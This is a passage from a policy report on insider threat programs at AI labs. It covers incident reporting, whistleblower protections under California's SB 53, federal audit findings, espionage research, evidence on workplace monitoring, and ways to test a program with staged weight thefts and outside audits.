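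The lab should call the FBI quickly about a hidden recorder, stolen weights or an approach by a foreign intelligence service. It can handle a broken rule or a careless upload itself. Unlike a cleared contractor, a company without classified work generally has no duty to call, but it can't obtain search warrants or arrest anyone. The lab should ask the agents whether firing the suspect now would harm their investigation. Alfozan lost his job on the day of his arrest, nine days after the discovery. If the lab is a frontier developer, it must also report any theft of model weights that leads to death or injury to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent.

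Finally, the team closes the case and records why. The lab can dismiss someone for planting a recorder without deciding whether they are a spy, and the file should give only the reason the lab can prove. Alfozan's trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), so a company in OpenAI's position should mark its file for review after the verdict. If the lab finds that it suspected the wrong person, it should restore their access, tell anyone who heard the suspicion that it was false, and delete whatever it no longer needs.

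A better lock might have made the reporting and response unnecessary. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers similarly called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. For a conference room, that means occasional searches for hidden devices and a door that opens only for authorized badges.

### When the suspect is a whistleblower

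A team that can search logs and question staff can also find out who complained to a regulator. In the logs, an employee preparing a complaint may look like an insider threat, since either might read documents outside their project, copy a few and contact an outsider.

Companies look for leakers. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information. In 2024, OpenAI fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers, and had earlier warned board members that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but it could discourage employees at other labs from reporting weak security.

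California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff who report concerns. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell directors about reports every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

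SB 53 leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the act covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean most of a lab's safety and security staff or only a few people. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The act applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in January 2026 LawAI knew of two, OpenAI and xAI. The labor commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation. The act's whistleblower section doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

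Contractors, who do much of the testing of dangerous models, are not covered either. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that such late changes left the protection weaker than it looks. But other California law protects all employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the authorities, including employees outside the safety team.

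Congress had passed no equivalent by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged it to strengthen the existing proposals. The next month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More general federal rules help a little. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting securities violations. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such laws don't help when the danger an employee sees is still legal.

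A lab therefore needs safeguards of its own, and four would do most of the work:

- **A separate channel.** A board committee or outside law firm receives safety reports, and the insider threat team cannot read them. The channel runs outside the company's network, because software that records screens or keystrokes could identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI notes that someone who reports in good faith but without "reasonable cause" may have no claim under the act if the company finds out who they are and retaliates.
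- **A fixed reason for opening a case.** The team needs evidence of a suspicious transfer, payment, approach or act of sabotage. Criticizing managers or talking to a regulator is never enough.
- **An outside check.** If the suspect is known to have raised a safety concern, a lawyer from outside the team must confirm that the evidence would justify the same search of anyone else. That record would also help the lab defend itself under SB 53.
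- **No hunting for journalists' sources.** Human resources and lawyers deal with press leaks. The insider threat team joins only if there is evidence that weights, code or secret training methods also left the company.

A spy could try to exploit these rules by filing a safety complaint as cover. The complaint should not stop an inquiry based on separate evidence. If logs show that an engineer copied model weights to a personal drive the day after writing to the attorney general, the lab should investigate the copying but not the letter.

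## Judging whether the program works

The government has run insider threat programs since 2011, but its record gives AI labs little evidence about whether vetting, alerts and reporting rules work. Auditors have mostly checked whether agencies built what the rules require, and very little public research tests whether those measures stop insider threats.

### What auditors found in federal agencies

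The Department of Energy, which guards nuclear weapons secrets, started its insider threat program in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reviewed the federal minimum standards and four independent assessments of the program. It found that more than eight years after the program began, the department still had not put seven required measures in place. The independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but the department did not formally track what it did about them.

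GAO attributed much of this to divided responsibility and poor budgeting. The program's senior official worked in the security office, but the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy, controlled incident analysis and response. The department had not determined what staff and money the program needed, and its budget included no dedicated funds for the contractor-run weapons sites to carry out their part of the program. In December 2024, a revised order put the analysis center under the senior official. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, but the department was still working on its tracking system and determining what resources the program needed.

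An AI company has fewer layers and shouldn't need ten years. It could still repeat the split, particularly if it sets up a counterintelligence group alongside its insider threat team, so one executive should be in charge of both.

The newest audit concerns the Federal Reserve Board, which looks more like an AI company because it employs hundreds of economists and much of what it protects is sensitive economic information. *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026), published on July 15 by the Board's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded that the Board did not identify or manage insider risks proactively or effectively. The Board had no process for identifying its critical assets and no central program. Another federal financial regulator had a more mature program, which suggests that such a program is feasible for an agency of this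 kind.

A month earlier, the Federal Reserve OIG (2026) had found that the Board did not require employees with access to sensitive information to report foreign travel. It recommended that the Board decide by position who should report personal trips. An auditor who took the same view would mark down the example lab, which asks for travel reports only when someone takes a company device. The missing rule would not be evidence that travel reports would have exposed anyone, but the lab should write down its reasons for omitting it.

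Cleared contractors get more regular inspections. DCSA did more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 violations, according to ExecutiveGov. GAO reports that 58.9 percent of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, and that 6.5 percent were access breaches or unauthorized disclosures, so most of the violations were probably careless. GAO also reports that foreign entities try to get classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year, but counts of violations can't measure how many of those attempts succeed undetected.

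These audits are good evidence that agencies with legal mandates and years to prepare can still fail to build a basic program. They don't show whether an agency that met every standard would lose fewer secrets. New evidence may also become scarcer. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that inspectors general at cabinet departments are issuing fewer audits as their staffs shrink.

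### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023, he posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

The Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira acted alone but that members of his unit failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Colleagues had seen him write notes on classified material and look at intelligence unrelated to his job. His supervisors told him to stop but did not know he was posting documents online.

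A few people who knew more than the rest deliberately left details out of what they passed on because they feared security officials might overreact. The inspector general judged that a full report from any of them would probably have ended the leaks months earlier. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty.

Teixeira's unit belonged to a department with one of the government's largest insider threat efforts, and the people around him noticed warning signs. Better monitoring software might have helped, but the more basic problem was that colleagues did not trust security officials to respond sensibly. To build that trust, a lab has to show staff, using anonymized examples, that most reports lead to a conversation or a small change in access, rather than just telling them to report more.

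Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The inspector general started with a known leaker and worked backward. Nobody knows how many other airmen took notes or read too widely in those months without leaking anything.

### Learning from offenders who were found

Research on spies has the same weakness. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has published studies of American spies since 1992. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), describes 209 people. Courts convicted most of them. Others defected, died or received immunity before trial, but left clear evidence of spying.

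The most relevant group for a company is the 67 people who began spying after 1989. Sixty percent of them volunteered, and 68 percent received no payment. Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent among those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 percent. A program that looked only for debts or foreign recruiters would have missed many of these people.

A lab can't use the study to decide whom to suspect, because the study has no comparison group of honest employees. For example, 91 percent of the recent spies were men, but Herbig notes that men hold four times as many of the government and military jobs that give access to secrets as women do. If men and women in those jobs were equally likely to spy, 80 percent of the spies would be men. The same caution applies to divorce, debt and relatives abroad, which are common among people who never steal anything.

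Herbig uses only simple descriptive statistics because the numbers are small, and accepts that undoubtedly some spies remain undetected and may be more careful than the 209 in the study. The study covers only American citizens, so it can't be used to judge whether a foreign researcher is a greater risk than an American one.

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute keeps a database of more than 3,000 insider incidents, drawn largely from court records and news reports. It includes fraud, sabotage and theft at private companies, so its cases are closer to what an AI lab faces than Cold War spy cases are. Many of those who stole intellectual property did so in the month before they left, which is why security advisers tell companies to review departing employees' file transfers.

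That advice is sound, but the pattern may partly reflect where employers look. They watch people who are leaving most closely, so they are most likely to discover thefts then. An engineer who copied a few files a month for years and stayed in the job might never appear in the database.

Surveys of employers also leave it unclear whether insider threat programs work. The Software Engineering Institute's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) shows that between 34 and 55 percent of organizations reported an insider incident in surveys from 2004 to 2018, with no steady decline. The programs may have done little good, or organizations may have become better at noticing incidents.

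### Whether fair treatment lowers the risk

Carnegie Mellon researchers have also asked whether employers can make insiders less likely to turn against them. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) first examined three cases of disgruntled insiders. All three felt that their organization did not support them. Only one scored badly on relations with coworkers, so employees who get along with their coworkers can still be disgruntled.

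The researchers then surveyed one person from each of 23 organizations who knew about its insider cases. Respondents estimated how well their organization supported its staff and how often employees committed theft or sabotage using computers. Each extra point on a five-point scale of support was associated with about 1.04 points less misbehavior (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness, the figure was 0.35 (interval 0.12 to 0.78).

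These differences are large, but the evidence is weak. The same person guessed both numbers, and someone who likes their employer may rate it well on everything. Misbehavior could also make managers less generous, rather than the reverse. Moore and colleagues say that the results don't generalize to other organizations and that they haven't tested whether support causes the difference. They also built a simulation in which higher satisfaction halved incidents over 20 years, but it isn't separate evidence because it assumes that a fixed share of disgruntled employees will attack.

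A later article on the same research, *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, argues that the evidence is already strong enough for companies to act. It recommends pairing controls with support, for example by combining penalties for breaking rules with a confidential way to complain about them. A lab should probably take the advice, because fair pay and competent managers are worth having even if they don't reduce insider risk. But it shouldn't cut back its controls on model weights, because contented staff might still steal them.

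### How monitoring affects trust and conduct

The evidence on monitoring is better, though most of it comes from ordinary workplaces and not from research laboratories. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples from earlier studies. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

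| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Misconduct at work | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Across 11 samples with 2,815 people in total, monitored employees misbehaved slightly more than unmonitored ones. The correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in misconduct between people. The misconduct included minor things like using the internet for personal reasons. The correlation may also arise because employers with more misconduct install more monitoring.

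The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.31 where the system gave employees feedback and −0.25 where they had performance targets. A lab should therefore forbid managers from using security logs to judge how hard people work.

Monitoring may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, a repost of an article by the researchers, describes studies in which monitored people felt less responsible for their actions and became more likely to act against their own moral standards. In one experiment with about 200 workers, those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

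The best evidence on the other side comes from *Cleaning House*, in which Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because the existing staff changed their behavior. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

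These findings may be compatible, because the restaurant software looked for particular kinds of theft in sales records, while many of the other studies involved employers who watched how people worked all day. Recording every researcher's keystrokes resembles that constant supervision, whereas an alert on any export of weights is closer to the restaurant software. If that comparison holds, a lab would get most of the benefit from a few narrow rules that everyone knows about. Nobody has tested this in an AI company, and model weights are worth far more to a thief than the cash in a till.

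### Tests a lab can run

The example lab can't learn from general research whether its own program works, but it can measure several things itself. It should start measuring before it introduces new rules, so that it has a baseline.

The most informative test is a simulated theft. The lab makes a file of random numbers with the same size and format as its real weights, stores it under the same protection, and asks testers with an ordinary researcher's access to steal it. Only a board member, a lawyer and one executive outside the program know the date. The testers might copy the whole file at once, send it in small pieces over a month, put it on a drive, persuade a busy colleague to approve an export, or give the job to an AI agent. For each attempt, the lab records whether a control blocked it, whether anyone noticed, and how soon.

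Catching a few test attempts is weak evidence that the program works. A program that misses one attempt in four would still catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time, so ten catches suggest only that the miss rate is probably below a quarter. The lab would need about 30 catches in a row to be similarly confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. Even then, the result applies only to methods the testers thought of. To test how well it protects its training methods, the lab can plant a false but plausible research result and see whether a tester from an unrelated team can find it and send it out.

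The lab should also measure the time from when the first log entry or worrying remark occurred to when someone reviewed it. For Linwei Ding at Google, that would have been about 19 months. Dividing the delay into stages helps because a slow report from a colleague needs a different remedy from an alert that sat unread for a week. The lab should look at the longest delays as well as the typical one.

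The useful figure for alerts is the share that turn out to be real, meaning that somebody broke a rule, deliberately or not. Suppose the lab investigates 40 alerts in three months and finds five careless transfers and one deliberate one. The share is 15 percent, which is respectable given how rare theft is. If one rule produced 20 of those alerts and none was real, the lab should change or drop that rule. It should also check who is being wrongly flagged. If foreign staff are 30 percent of the people a rule covers but 60 percent of those it wrongly flags, the rule may be picking up something like late-night calls to family in another time zone.

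A lab could raise the share of its alerts that are real to nearly 100 percent by flagging only the most blatant thefts. It should therefore read this figure alongside the results of the staged attempts, which show what the alerts miss.

Reports from staff show whether people trust the program. The lab should count reports by department and note how many people report something that happened to them, such as an odd approach from a recruiter. If one group of 200 people sends a dozen reports a year and another sends none, someone should find out why. After each confirmed case, the team can ask colleagues what they had noticed but not reported, and promise not to punish them for the answer. This can detect the kind of partial reporting that occurred in Teixeira's unit. The lab could also have a fake recruiter offer some employees a paid "consultation" and count how many report it. It should tell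 staff beforehand that it runs such tests and never discipline anyone who fails one.

Departures and declined offers can show whether the program is driving people away. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes research finding that candidates may be less likely to accept a job at a company that monitors its staff heavily, and that giving the usual justifications did not make such companies look more ethical. The lab should compare departures and declined offers by nationality, because foreign researchers are likely to feel the effects first.

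Suppose 900 of the lab's staff are foreign nationals, and 16 percent of them leave in a year, compared with 12 percent of everyone else. That is 36 more departures than if the rates were equal, which is unlikely to be chance. Among the 60 foreign nationals who can move weights or switch off safeguards, the same gap would be only two or three departures, which could easily be chance. Visa rules or a competitor's pay could also explain a gap, so the lab should ask people why they left. Human resources should hold this data and give the insider threat team only totals. For candidates, an anonymous, voluntary survey after the hiring decision is safer than asking about nationality during interviews.

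The lab should count the research time the program takes up. If each of the 600 people in the upper two vetting tiers lost an hour a week waiting for access or approvals, the lab would lose about 28,800 hours a year, the equivalent of 14 full-time researchers. Protecting the weights might justify that loss, but the directors should know about it. The lab can take waiting times from its access system and ask a random sample of researchers about other lost time. It should also look for workarounds, such as results kept in personal documents, because a rule that people routinely evade takes up time and protects little.

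### Figures that can mislead

Many programs rate themselves on a maturity scale, such as one based on the task force's framework. This can help a team plan, but the people who assign the score often depend on it for their budget or reputation. The scale also mostly records which safeguards exist, so a lab could truthfully report that it has a policy, a working group and monitoring software even if none of them stopped a researcher from taking the dummy weights.

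The number of alerts is even less useful. An analyst can double it just by lowering a threshold. It may fall because staff have become more careful, because the team wrote better rules, or because a logging tool stopped working and nobody noticed.

A year with no detected thefts is slightly more likely with a bad program than with a good one, though directors may find it the most reassuring result. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that someone steals from the lab. A good program that catches 90 percent of thieves would detect nothing in 82 percent of years, while a bad one that catches 10 percent would detect nothing in 98 percent.

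The good program might also deter some thieves, but even if it halved the chance of a theft, 91 percent of its years would be quiet, still fewer than with the bad program. Google found Ding's first uploads more than a year after he made them, so its 2022 figures would not have included them.

### What an outside auditor could check

An outside auditor can correct for some of this optimism, provided the company lets the auditor choose what to examine. The first two recommendations from the Federal Reserve OIG are a good start. They tell the Board to define its critical assets and assess the risks to them, and to create a central hub that collects information from across the agency. At the example lab, an auditor could check the following:

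| Question | What the auditor does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lab know what it has to protect? | Searches storage systems for copies of weights that are missing from the asset list | An old copy on a forgotten cluster is as good as the original |
| Who can copy weights or switch off safeguards? | Takes permissions directly from the systems and compares them with the lab's list of 150 | People often keep access after they change teams |
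| Does information reach the team? | Picks ten events from HR, IT and building records that the team should have heard about | The Energy Department divided this work between two offices |
| Do colleagues report everything they know? | Interviews people privately about a few closed cases | Members of Teixeira's unit held details back |
| Does the team follow up confirmed violations? | Checks whether it searched the person's earlier transfers, and how soon | Google did not do this promptly after it caught Ding |
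| Do analysts respect the program's limits? | Selects some of their searches at random and asks for the reason for each | Analysts can look up colleagues out of curiosity |
| Has the lab fixed earlier problems? | Repeats the test that failed, without relying on a status report | The Energy Department did not track nearly 50 findings |

The auditor should also run some of the staged thefts, because the lab's own testers may avoid embarrassing their colleagues. A team of three could probably do all this in a few weeks. Companies that signed the White House accord have to hire auditors by December 31 and could add the checks to those contracts.

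The auditor should report to a committee of the board, because the executive in charge of the program has an interest in a good result. The full report would help thieves, so the lab should publish only a summary of what the auditor tested, how many tests the lab failed and when it expects to fix the problems. An auditor can measure how much someone with ordinary access manages to take in a test and how many days pass before anyone notices, but can't establish that the company has no spies, so neither version of the report should claim that.
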